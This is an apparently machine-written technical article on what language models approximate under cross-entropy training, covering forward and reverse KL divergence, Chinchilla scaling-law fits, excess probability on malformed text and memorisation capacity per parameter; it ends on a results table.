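# What language models approximate when they cannot reach the prediction optimum

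## What is a language model trained to approximate, and why does it fall short?

A language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. It generates text by drawing a piece at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating. To build a chatbot, a developer first trains a model on a very large collection of text purely to predict what comes next. This produces a base model, which the developer then trains to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The first stage has an exact mathematical target, the true probabilities of text, but no finite model reaches it.

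A language model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Predicting them one at a time loses no information, because the probability of a whole passage is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the next-token probabilities and the probabilities of whole passages determine each other. A model that got every next-token probability right would therefore produce whole documents at the right frequencies.

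Aboulalaâ defines the true probability of a passage as its relative frequency among all passages of the same length, so a common misconception has a higher true probability than an obscure fact. In practice, the target also depends on which text the developer chooses. DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model it built in 2022, on a mixture of 45% web pages, 30% books, 10% news, 10% text from a second web collection, 4% computer code and 1% Wikipedia.

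### Cross-entropy and its optimum

During training, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually came next, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and infinite for zero. These figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts them to bits. The average penalty over the text is the cross-entropy loss. Training takes many steps, each of which slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to lower this loss on a small batch of text.

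Two lines of algebra show what the loss rewards. Write p(y|x) for the true probability of token y after context x, q(y|x) for the model's probability, and E_p for an average over real text. Then

L(q) = E_p[−log q(y|x)] = E_p[−log p(y|x)] + E_p[log (p(y|x) / q(y|x))]

L(q) = entropy of the text + forward KL divergence from p to q.

The entropy measures the unpredictability of the text itself and does not depend on q, so training cannot change it. The second term, the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative. Since log t is at most t − 1, the average of log(q/p) over the data is at most the average of q/p − 1, which is at most zero. The divergence is the negative of the first average, so it is at least zero. It equals zero only when q matches p in every context that occurs. The model with the true probabilities, the prediction optimum, therefore has the lowest possible loss,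 and a real model's excess loss is the difference between its loss and that minimum.

The reverse KL divergence swaps the roles of the two distributions, averaging log(q/p) over text that the model itself generates. Suppose that after some context, real text continues with "yes" 75% of the time and "no" 25% of the time. A model that gives 90% to "yes" and 10% to "no" has a forward divergence of 0.092 nats and a reverse divergence of 0.072. If the model gives "yes" 100%, the reverse divergence is only 0.29 nats, but the forward divergence is infinite because the model gives zero probability to "no", which does occur in real text. Cross-entropy training minimises the forward divergence, which makes models mass-covering, meaning that they tend to give some probability to everything the data contain.

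### Three models that are easy to confuse

The Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), explains the shortfall by splitting a trained model's loss into parts, based on a comparison of three predictors. The first is the prediction optimum, the best of all functions from contexts to probabilities. The second is the best-in-class model, which has the lowest loss on the full distribution of text among all transformers (the standard architecture of language models) with a given number of parameters. The third is the model that training returns after a limited number of steps on a limited sample.

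The best-in-class model differs from the optimum because a transformer of that size almost certainly cannot express the true distribution, a problem statisticians call misspecification. As Aboulalaâ describes, with ever more data the fitted model converges to the member of its family with the smallest forward KL divergence from the truth. Which model is best also depends on the loss. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025), Rohatgi, Block and colleagues construct cases in which the family contains a model that generates good long sequences, but next-token training selects another that generates much worse ones.

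Training also does not find the best model in the class. It does not even find the model with the lowest loss on the training text, because developers typically stop after one pass over the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues note.

These distinctions matter to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend. Some arguments for the safety of prediction describe only the optimum. A perfect predictor of human writing would output what people would have written, and it could not lower its loss by doing anything else. A loss is called "outer aligned at the optimum" if all its perfect minimisers are aligned with our goals. But people use the model that training produced, and a low average loss doesn't show where that model's errors are. An average excess loss of 0.2 nats per token could come from a small error on every token, or from an excess of 20 nats on one token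 in a hundred and none on the rest.

### Four reasons for the gap

A model may fall short because it has too few parameters to store every name, date and idiom, or the habits of every author. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, attribute part of this shortfall to the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Models represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. In Liu and Gore's account, the resulting loss is inversely proportional to the width.

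A language model may also have too little computation per token. A standard transformer sends every token through the same fixed stack of layers, whether the next token is an obvious "of" or the middle digit of a long multiplication. The rule for multiplication is short and easy to store, but carrying it out takes many steps, and a larger memory does not supply them. Liu and Gore find that the loss from limited depth falls only in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They attribute this to most layers, which seem to make similar small corrections whose errors average out, rather than each building a new stage of reasoning on the last.

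Training data is also limited. Even in a corpus of trillions of tokens, most long contexts occur once or never. A model that copied the corpus frequencies exactly would give probability zero to every new passage. A model therefore has to generalise from similar contexts, and it can do so wrongly because its sample is finite.

The last reason is imperfect optimisation. Training stops while the loss is still falling, and nothing guarantees that small downhill steps lead to the best setting of billions of parameters. Liu and Gore give this reason the most weight. A transformer turns its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which weakens the training signal as predictions sharpen. The loss then falls roughly as one over the cube root of training time. They conclude that more steps, possibly on repeated text, may help more than additional unique text. Their paper is a position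 paper, and the more common view is that the shape of these loss curves comes from regularities in the data. When they fitted the exponents freely to the Chinchilla runs, they got 0.87 for width, 0.97 for depth and 0.34 for data. These are reasonably near the 1, 1 and 1/3 of their theory, though the depth figure has a standard deviation of 0.20.

### The size of the gap

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to their final losses:

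L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of the prediction optimum. The term in N is the gap between that loss and the loss of the best-in-class model, and the term in D is the gap between the best-in-class model's loss and the trained model's loss. These two terms cover four causes of the shortfall. The term in N covers both limited parameters and limited computation per token, because the two grow together in an ordinary transformer. The term in D covers both scarce data and unfinished optimisation, because in a single pass more data means more training steps.

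The published fit was E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the term in N is 0.083 and the term in D is 0.163. Together they give an excess loss of about 0.25 nats per token, out of a total loss of 1.94.

That fit is now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published figure and refitted the formula without five outliers. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Two faults explain the difference. The 2022 fitting program averaged its errors instead of summing them, which made it stop too early, as the original team confirmed. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 then inflated the data term by about a further 13% at typical dataset sizes.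 With the corrected fit, Chinchilla's excess loss falls to about 0.16 nats.

Liu and Gore fitted the same recovered data twice more with their own exponents, once with a single term for model size and once with separate terms for width and depth. The table shows all four fits applied to Chinchilla.

| Fit | E | Model-size term | Data term | Excess loss | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
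| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.25 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.16 | 1.97 |
| Liu and Gore, one size term | 1.76 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| Liu and Gore, width and depth | 1.79 | 0.047 + 0.037 | 0.097 | 0.18 | 1.97 |

The fits nearly agree on the total but disagree by more than half on the excess. This is expected, because experiments measure the total, while how it splits into entropy and excess depends on the fitted curve.

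An excess of 0.16 to 0.25 nats means that the optimum would give the actual next token a probability 17% to 28% higher than Chinchilla does, as a geometric average. This difference compounds, so over a thousand tokens the optimum would typically assign the real document a probability at least 10^69 times as high as the model does. The gap also closes slowly. On the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, halving both terms of the excess takes about seven times the parameters and nearly seven times the data, which is about fifty times the computation. Liu and Gore put the factor for computation at 64. Better architectures and training methods can reduce these requirements, but the excess never reaches zero at finite size under any formula of this form.

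### E is an extrapolation

E is the loss at which the curve would level off with infinitely many parameters and infinite data, if it kept its shape that far. Nobody has observed E. Besiroglu and colleagues read the losses from a colour scale that ran from 2.00 to 5.00 nats, and every value of E in the table is below 2.00.

A few hundred data points are not much to estimate E from. The standard error on the 2024 value is only 0.03, but it assumes the formula is correct and doesn't account for other fits of nearly equal quality. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) ran the standard fitting procedure on four sets of training runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data, then searched for other parameter values that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest training run, the computation needed to reach a given loss differed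 between curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure missed the best achievable fit by 2% to 180%. But on synthetic data, two fits certified to be within 1% of the best still differed by a factor of about 75. These differences matter most for E, the loss the curves approach infinitely far beyond the data.

Even a perfectly estimated E would not necessarily equal the entropy of text. E is measured per token, so it depends on how the vocabulary splits words, and it also depends on the mixture of text. Liu and Gore get an E of 1.54 for Farseer, a separately designed family of models. E would also include any loss that no realistic increase in size removes, such as the loss on tokens that follow from a rule requiring too much computation.

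One can try to measure the entropy directly by running a model on fresh text. The model's loss is an upper bound on the text's entropy, because the KL divergence is never negative. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 short stories from Reddit and obtained a loss of 2.56 nats per token. At three to four characters per token, this is about one bit per character, close to what Claude Shannon estimated around 1950 by having people guess the next letter. The figure is well above the values of E in the table, but fiction is harder to predict than much of the web, and the tokens also differ. Badger and Neligeorge (2025) report in *Know Your Limits* that two much larger models reach 0.54 and 0.55 bits per byte on excerpts from the Pile, a text corpus. They nonetheless consider accurate entropy estimates from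 ordinary next-token models computationally infeasible for now.

An upper bound on entropy gives a lower bound on excess loss. If a stronger model's loss is 0.08 nats lower than a weaker model's on the same unseen text, the weaker model's excess loss there is at least 0.08 nats. Chinchilla beat its predecessor Gopher by about that much on a standard set of Wikipedia articles, although Hoffmann and colleagues warn that some test text may have leaked into Chinchilla's larger training set. The strongest model's excess loss remains unknown because there is no better model to compare it with.

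The entropy also depends on how much context the predictor sees. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured the loss of four models at different distances into a document. On web text, the loss was still falling after about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, whereas on poetry it seemed to reach a plateau. Their results do not rule out an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually falls to zero. The optimum in the Chinchilla analysis is the best predictor for contexts up to a fixed maximum length, so a predictor that sees more of the same document could have a lower loss.

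## Does cross-entropy training spread probability widely or concentrate it?

Cross-entropy training spreads probability widely because the forward KL divergence penalises leaving out real text far more heavily than including impossible text. A model that cannot match the true distribution therefore ends up less certain, on average, than the data warrant, and assigns some probability to text that nobody would write.

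### Missing text and impossible text

Each string contributes p log(p/q) to the forward divergence, where p is its true probability and q is the model's. If the string occurs in the data, this term grows without limit as q approaches zero. If the string never occurs, p is zero and so is the term, whatever q is. Putting probability on impossible text therefore increases the divergence only indirectly, because the model's probabilities add up to one and less remains for real text.

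*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates exactly how much the forward divergence increases when a model puts probability on impossible strings. Let Z be the share of the model's probability that falls on possible strings. Removing the rest and scaling up the probabilities of possible strings in proportion lowers the forward divergence by −log Z. The reduction is 0.01 nats if 1% of the probability was on impossible strings, 0.11 nats if 10% was, and 0.69 nats if half was. These figures are per string, so for documents of a thousand tokens even the largest is less than 0.001 nats per token.

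In the reverse divergence, each string contributes q log(q/p). This is infinite if the model gives any probability to a string that never occurs, and zero for every string that the model leaves out. Omissions therefore increase the divergence only slightly. According to *CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on video generation, if the data fall into separate groups, a model that reproduces one group perfectly and omits the others has a reverse divergence of minus the log of that group's share. For a model that omits half of the data, this is 0.69 nats.

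None of this matters for a model that can fit the data, because both divergences are zero only at the true distribution. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, show that the two also push the model's parameters in the same direction when the relative error is small on every token. A low average divergence doesn't guarantee that every relative error is small, since large ones on rare tokens hardly affect the average.

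### A model that cannot remember the first word

Suppose the data consist of two strings, "New York" and "Los Angeles", each with probability one half. Suppose also that the model cannot use the first word to predict the second, so it must assign the same second-word probabilities after "New" as after "Los".

Let a be the model's probability that the first word is "New", and b its probability that the second word is "York". The loss is

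−½ log(ab) − ½ log((1 − a)(1 − b)),

which is lowest when a and b are both one half. The model then chooses the two words independently, and "New York", "Los Angeles", "New Angeles" and "Los York" each have probability 25%. Half of its samples are not real strings. Its loss is log 4 and the entropy of the data is log 2, so its forward divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats.

The reverse divergence of this model is infinite because it produces mismatched pairs that never occur in the data. Without memory, a model can avoid mismatched pairs only by producing the same string every time. It then gives probability 1 to a string whose true probability is one half, so its reverse divergence is also log 2. The result is the same whether that string is "New York" or "Los Angeles".

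The same happens with K equally likely strings in which each first word has its own second word. The model with the lowest forward divergence spreads its probability evenly over all K² combinations of first and second words. Only K of these are real strings, so on average one sample in K is real. The model with the lowest reverse divergence always produces the same real string. The first model's forward divergence and the second model's reverse divergence are both log K.

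| K | Model | Samples that are real strings | Real strings it can produce | Forward divergence (nats) | Reverse divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Independent uniform choices | 50% | 2 of 2 | 0.69 | Infinite |
| 2 | One string every time | 100% | 1 of 2 | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 100 | Independent uniform choices | 1% | 100 of 100 | 4.61 | Infinite |
| 100 | One string every time | 100% | 1 of 100 | Infinite | 4.61 |

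With K = 100, cross-entropy training would give a model that can produce every real string, but 99% of its samples would be wrong. Its probabilities for the first word are correct, so all of its excess loss comes from the second word. If the model could condition the second word on the first, both divergences would fall to zero and the choice between them would not matter.

The usual illustration of the contrast fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Suppose the peaks have equal weight, centres at −3 and 3, and standard deviations of 1. The curve with the lowest forward divergence has the same mean and variance as the data, so its centre is 0 and its standard deviation is 3.2. It is highest at 0, where its density is about 28 times that of the data. The curve with the lowest reverse divergence lies almost exactly on one peak. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026), a paper on training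 small models from large ones, uses a picture of this kind. But a bell curve can have only one peak, whereas a language model can easily give high probability to several next tokens at once, so its limits are more like the missing memory in the paired-word example.

### Forward training makes models too uncertain

Zucchet and Linderman prove that a model trained on the forward divergence has too much entropy, and they calculate the excess. Multiplying all of a model's raw token scores by a number slightly above 1 makes every prediction a little sharper. The first-order effect on the loss is proportional to the average score of tokens drawn from the model minus the average score of tokens drawn from the data. At a minimum of the loss this effect is zero, so the two averages are equal.

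A token's log-probability is its score minus a constant for that context. The average of −log q is therefore also the same for both kinds of token. For tokens from the data, this average is the model's loss. For tokens from the model, it is the model's entropy. The loss equals the entropy of the data plus the excess loss, which gives

average entropy of the model = average entropy of the data + forward divergence.

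The paired words satisfy this equation. With K = 2, the data's entropy (0.69 nats) and the divergence (0.69 nats) add up to the model's entropy (1.39 nats), apart from rounding.

Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the equation might fail for real models. Zucchet and Linderman tested it on four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion, all trained on published data. On about two million tokens per model, entropy closely matched loss at every size. If the same holds for Chinchilla, its average entropy was too high by the full amount of its excess loss.

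The equation describes an average over contexts, so a model can be overconfident in some contexts if it is underconfident enough in others. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that pretrained models assign probability to continuations that don't occur in the data. The match between entropy and loss is consistent with that, but it doesn't show which tokens receive the extra probability. They could be real continuations whose probability the model overestimates.

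### When reverse KL stops concentrating probability

Ordinary training cannot use the reverse divergence, because that would require the true probability of whatever the model generates. In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to match the next-token probabilities of a larger model, the teacher. Because the teacher's probabilities can be computed exactly, the developer can train the student with either divergence and compare the results.

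Zucchet and Linderman first compared the two in a simple model of next-token prediction. Each context is a fixed random list of 128 numbers. The student multiplies this list by a learned matrix and turns the result into probabilities for 64 tokens. The teacher has a separate random distribution for each context. The student uses the same matrix for all contexts, so it can fit only a limited number of them. Across runs, the number of contexts ranged from 192 to 67,584, and the teacher's predictions ranged from all probability on one token to a spread equivalent to 32 equally likely tokens.

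With few contexts, the student nearly matched the teacher, and training with either divergence gave almost the same entropy. With more contexts, forward training raised the student's entropy above the teacher's, and reverse training lowered it below. But when there were too many contexts, or the teacher's predictions were too spread out, the reverse-trained student's entropy jumped above the teacher's as well.

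The reverse divergence has two parts that explain this jump:

reverse divergence = average of −log p over the model's own samples − entropy of the model.

The first part favours tokens to which the teacher gives high probability, while the second favours spreading probability across tokens. As the teacher's predictions become more even, the first part varies less from token to token and the second dominates. Zucchet and Linderman prove that for a nearly uniform teacher, both divergences lead to the same solution. In that limit, the entropy of a student with 2,048 contexts would fall short of the maximum by only a sixteenth as much as the teacher's does.

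The example of paired words gives a similar result if mismatched pairs sometimes occur. Suppose a share of the data with K = 2 consists of "New Angeles" and "Los York" in equal parts. The forward optimum is still to choose both words independently and uniformly. If the share is 1%, the reverse optimum gives about 98% of its probability to one matched pair. This preference weakens as the share rises, and above 11.9%, or 1/(1 + e²), the reverse optimum is the same as the forward one. Reverse KL is therefore mode-seeking only when the text between the modes, here the mismatched pairs, is rare enough.

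Zucchet and Linderman then ran twelve distillations with real language models. The student was always Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and the teachers had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion. For each teacher, they tried both divergences on mathematical solutions written by the teacher and on solutions written by the student. Forward training raised the student's average entropy and reverse training lowered it in every combination, though each combination was run only once. These students therefore seem to have been well short of the point where the effect of reverse training reverses. The choice of divergence affected entropy two to three times as much as the choice of who wrote the solutions.

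The extra entropy also seems to have affected accuracy. When the students sampled from their unmodified probabilities, forward training reduced accuracy while reverse training slightly raised it. When sampling favoured the likelier tokens, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, compared with 42.9% before distillation. Zucchet and Linderman suggest that much of the difference under unmodified sampling came from wrong tokens drawn by chance during long solutions.

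### An objection to the textbook contrast

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, argue that mode-covering and mode-seeking do not occur in language-model distillation. They say the textbook contrast between the two depends on fitting a continuous curve with a single peak, whereas a language model's predictions are discrete and can have any number of peaks.

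They support this with a calculation. Under the forward divergence, the gradient on a token's score is q − p, the student's probability minus the teacher's. It is zero for every token only if the two distributions are identical. The gradient under the reverse divergence is more complicated, but it is zero under the same condition. In small simulations, students trained on either divergence matched the teacher after 200 passes, whatever the shape of the teacher's distribution.

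This argument assumes that training can adjust the scores in each context freely. In a real model, the same parameters produce the scores in every context. In the paired-word example, the gradient on "York" is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 after "New" and 0.5 − 0 = +0.5 after "Los". Both contexts use the same score, so the two gradients cancel and training stops, even though the predictions are wrong in both contexts. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that the two divergences are equivalent only if the student has enough capacity and training finds the exact optimum, which rarely happens.

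Wu and colleagues also tested real models, distilling GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters into a version with 120 million, and LLaMA with 6.7 billion into TinyLLaMA with 1.1 billion. They scored the students' answers by word overlap with reference answers. Reverse training did better in five of six comparisons, by 0.08 to 1.71 points, and forward training did better in the sixth, by 0.84. These differences are small, but word overlap doesn't measure how widely a student spreads its probability, so the experiments don't contradict Zucchet and Linderman's entropy measurements.

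They add to the usual account by finding that, early in training, the forward divergence mainly corrects the teacher's most likely tokens, while the reverse divergence mainly corrects the unlikely ones. In *ToDi*, Jung, Yoon and colleagues likewise find that forward training raises tokens the student underestimates, while reverse training suppresses those it overestimates. Forward training corrects likely tokens first because the gradient's upward push on a token's score can't exceed the token's true probability. If that probability is 0.001, the push is at most 0.001, even though the penalty for giving the token no probability at all is infinite. A model can therefore estimate rare text badly when training stops, even if it would be mass-covering at its optimum.

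### Why rare text gets too little probability

The true probabilities of natural text are unknown, so nobody can check directly whether a model underestimates the probability of rare sentences. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by making an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to learn, which gave them the exact probability of any sequence. They then trained new models on a million sequences from this language and tested them on 500,000 others.

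The new models gave most of the test sequences too little probability, and the error was larger for rarer sequences. Some underestimation is unavoidable, because the average of log(p/q) over real sequences is the forward divergence, which is never negative. The models didn't overestimate common sequences to make up for it, which is more informative because it means the missing probability had to be somewhere else.

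LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in test sequences, making up to 30 edits to each. This produced 15 million altered sequences, most of them presumably malformed. A GPT-2 model assigned about the right probability to the lightly edited sequences but far too much to the heavily edited ones. It also overestimated the probability of entirely random sequences. LeBrun and colleagues conclude that language models spread probability too evenly over the space of possible sequences.

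So a model can give too little probability to real but rare text while spreading too much over other rare strings, most of them malformed. The same thing happens in the paired-word example with K = 100, where each real string has a true probability of 1% but the forward optimum gives it only 0.01%, and gives the 9,900 mismatched pairs a total of 99%.

Making some pairs more common than others also reproduces the larger errors on rarer sequences. If a pair has true probability w, the forward optimum without memory gives each of its words probability w, so the pair gets w². Every real pair loses probability this way, and rarer pairs lose a larger proportion of theirs. A pair that makes up half of the data gets 25%, which is half its true probability, while a pair that makes up 1% gets 0.01%, a hundredth of its true probability.

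Some models in this experiment, however, had the same architecture and size as the model that defined the language, so they could in principle have represented it exactly. Their errors came from limited data and training. By about the fifth pass over the data, a GPT-2 model had almost exactly the right probabilities for the sequences it had trained on, but it still underestimated the probabilities of new ones. Training on 30 million fresh sequences reduced the error, which then levelled off above zero. This suggests that a model can spread its probability too widely even when it has enough capacity. The experiment is limited, though, because text from a GPT-2 model is probably less structured than human text, and current models train on far more data.

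### Where the excess probability goes

The simplest answer is that it goes everywhere. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, propose treating a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one:

q = λp + (1 − λ)u.

Here u gives almost the same probability to every token in the vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. They give two reasons why training would produce something like this. First, a model cannot easily learn which tokens are impossible in a given context. Second, every batch is new in a single pass over the data, so the model does better if it leaves some probability for unexpected tokens.

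Spreading a small share of probability uniformly over the vocabulary adds little to the loss on each token but matters over a long passage. Suppose the share is 1% and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. Each impossible token gets a probability of about 0.0000002, and the loss rises by at most 0.01 nats per token. In a passage of 100 tokens, there is a 63% chance that at least one is drawn from the uniform share. Hewitt and colleagues showed what can happen next with a much older kind of language model, which predicts each word from counts of what followed the previous four. They added uniform smoothing and let the model generate text. Once it drew a word that had never followed the previous four, it had no counts for the new context, and the rest of the passage was nonsense. This is one reason developers often exclude unlikely tokens when they generate text.

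Hewitt and colleagues describe the mixture as an idealisation. They also let λ vary with the context and assume less smoothing where many words are plausible, which they call probably their most tenuous assumption. The paired words suggest a different pattern, in which the excess probability goes to words that would be right in another context. A model that fails to use the first word produces "New Angeles", whereas uniform smoothing would produce "New" followed by any word. LeBrun and colleagues' experiment supports some uniform smoothing, because their models overestimated the probability of even random sequences. But it doesn't show how much of the total probability these sequences receive, since a model can overestimate a sequence's probability by a factor of a million and still almost never produce it.

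Tokenization is a case where researchers know exactly which token sequences cannot appear in a real model's training data. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, always divides a given text in the same way. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "the" as a single token, never as "t" followed by "he", yet the model gives some probability to the second version and to a huge number of other divisions that never occur. Vieira and colleagues found that forcing models to use only the correct divisions improved their predictions of new text, for several models and text collections. These errors are harmless to a reader because both versions spell the same word, but they show that real models give probability to token sequences that no amount of training data would contain.

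Ungrammatical text is harder to use as evidence. Aboulalaâ notes that an ungrammatical sequence has a small but nonzero true probability, because people make mistakes. An ungrammatical sentence about an everyday event may also be more common than a grammatical one about something very odd. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) compared 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. When the two sentences in a pair had nearly the same meaning, the difference in a model's probabilities was related to the difference in human judgements. Across unrelated sentences, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical ones poorly. A model that assigns a higher probability to an ungrammatical sentence than to a grammatical one is therefore not necessarily wrong.

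Another way to detect excess probability is to measure a model's entropy as it generates text. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) gave base models with up to about 70 billion parameters the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem. They compared the models' entropy while generating up to 1,024 tokens with their loss on the human versions. The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on, while the models' entropy on their own text rose well above that loss and kept growing.

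This doesn't conflict with the match between entropy and loss that Zucchet and Linderman found, because they measured both on real text. Cao and colleagues had each model continue from its own earlier tokens, including any unlikely ones. High entropy alone doesn't prove the text is malformed, but they cite earlier work in which errors increased with entropy.

They explain the growth with a simplified model in which generation goes wrong whenever it draws a token that appeared only once in training. Token frequencies roughly follow a power law, where the token of rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. The chance of drawing a token seen only once is then proportional to m^(1/α − 1), where m is the number of training tokens. They measured α at about 1 for the Wikipedia passages and stories and 1.5 for code. More data should therefore help a lot with code but hardly at all with ordinary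 text, where new rare words keep appearing.

The results for real models were close to this prediction. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law to the difference between entropy and loss as models grew. For text, the exponents were about 0 in the older Llama 2 and Pythia models and −0.13 in the newer Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. For code, they were about −0.2 and −0.35. They suspect that the newer models did better because of changes in their training data, such as a late stage of training on higher-quality, less varied text. At an exponent of −0.10, reducing the difference tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

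## What does a model learn when it cannot store everything?

A model with limited capacity reaches its lowest loss by storing whatever reduces loss the most for the space it takes up. Grammar, common phrases and facts about famous people are worth storing, but facts about obscure people often are not. When the model lacks a specific fact, it predicts from a broader pattern it has stored, so its text stays fluent but the details it fills in are usually false.

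### What a stored bit is worth

Suppose a birthday takes 10 bits to store and comes up once in a billion tokens. Storing it saves 10 bits of loss each time, or 10^-8 bits per token on average, so each stored bit reduces average loss by 10^-9 bits. Now suppose a grammatical rule takes 1,000 bits to store and saves half a bit on one token in a hundred. It reduces average loss by 0.005 bits per token, or 5 × 10^-6 bits for each stored bit, which is 5,000 times as much as for the birthday. A model with limited capacity should therefore store the rule first, even though it takes 100 times as much space.

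In general,

value of a stored bit = frequency of use × bits saved per use / bits needed to store the item.

For an arbitrary fact, the last two quantities cancel, because storing 10 bits saves 10 bits. The value of each stored bit then equals the fact's frequency. The birthday would have to come up once every 200,000 tokens to be worth as much per bit as the grammatical rule.

The lowest-loss model of a given capacity stores the items with the highest value per bit. This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag that has a weight limit with the goods worth most for their weight. The training program does not rank items this way, and training may stop well short of the lowest-loss model.

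### How many bits fit in a parameter

Researchers measure capacity by training models on data with no pattern, which a model can only memorise. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies and found that models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could therefore store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

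Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead. They calculated how many fewer bits the training data takes to encode with the model than without it. As they enlarged the dataset, the difference levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits rather than 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. On real text, models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. With more data, they memorised less of it and relied more on general patterns, as the allocation rule would suggest.

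The number of bits a model stores per parameter depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorise random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes the range for language models to be 2 to 4 bits, and estimates the parameter counts of closed models from their factual knowledge.

At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, Chinchilla could hold 140 to 280 billion bits. On the corrected fit, the entropy of its 1.4 trillion training tokens is about 3.7 trillion bits, so it could have memorised at most about 8% of the unpredictable part of its training text.

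More computation does not increase a model's storage capacity. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that run the same layers several times for each token. These models still stored about 2 bits per parameter, although they were much better at combining the facts they had stored.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier researchers trained too briefly and tuned their models too little. They point out that Allen-Zhu and Li's models held only 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. In their own experiments, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a set of random facts perfectly within 40,000 exposures. As the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920, the necessary width grew only logarithmically.

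A parameter stored as a 16-bit number still can't hold more than 16 bits, and random facts can't be compressed. The slowly growing parameter count excludes the table of token vectors, which has a row for every person, place or thing and so grew with the number of facts. As the number of facts grows, most of the information must therefore end up in that table. The result shows that the rest of the network can be surprisingly small, but it doesn't refute the estimates of bits per parameter.

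### Facts that a model learns almost all at once

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when facts compete with ordinary text for a model's limited capacity. They invented people with random birth dates, birth cities, universities, subjects of study and employers, and described each person in different wording each time. They trained Pythia models on a mixture of these biographies and web text. They then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checked whether the model completed it correctly.

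When models train on biographies alone, the number they memorise grows steadily with their size. Gu and colleagues found a sudden jump when biographies were mixed with other text. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, 10% to 40% of which came from biographies. In each mixture, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size and then quickly rose above 60%. The smaller the share of biographies, the larger a model had to be to learn them.

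Changing the share while keeping the size fixed also produced a jump. The table shows the results for a model with 70 million parameters and 320,000 biographies, averaged over three runs.

| Biographies' share of the training text | Approximate appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 20% | 200 | 0.4% |
| 25% | 250 | 0.8% |
| 30% | 300 | 7.3% |
| 35% | 350 | 27.5% |
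| 40% | 400 | 40.4% |
| 45% | 450 | 58.1% |

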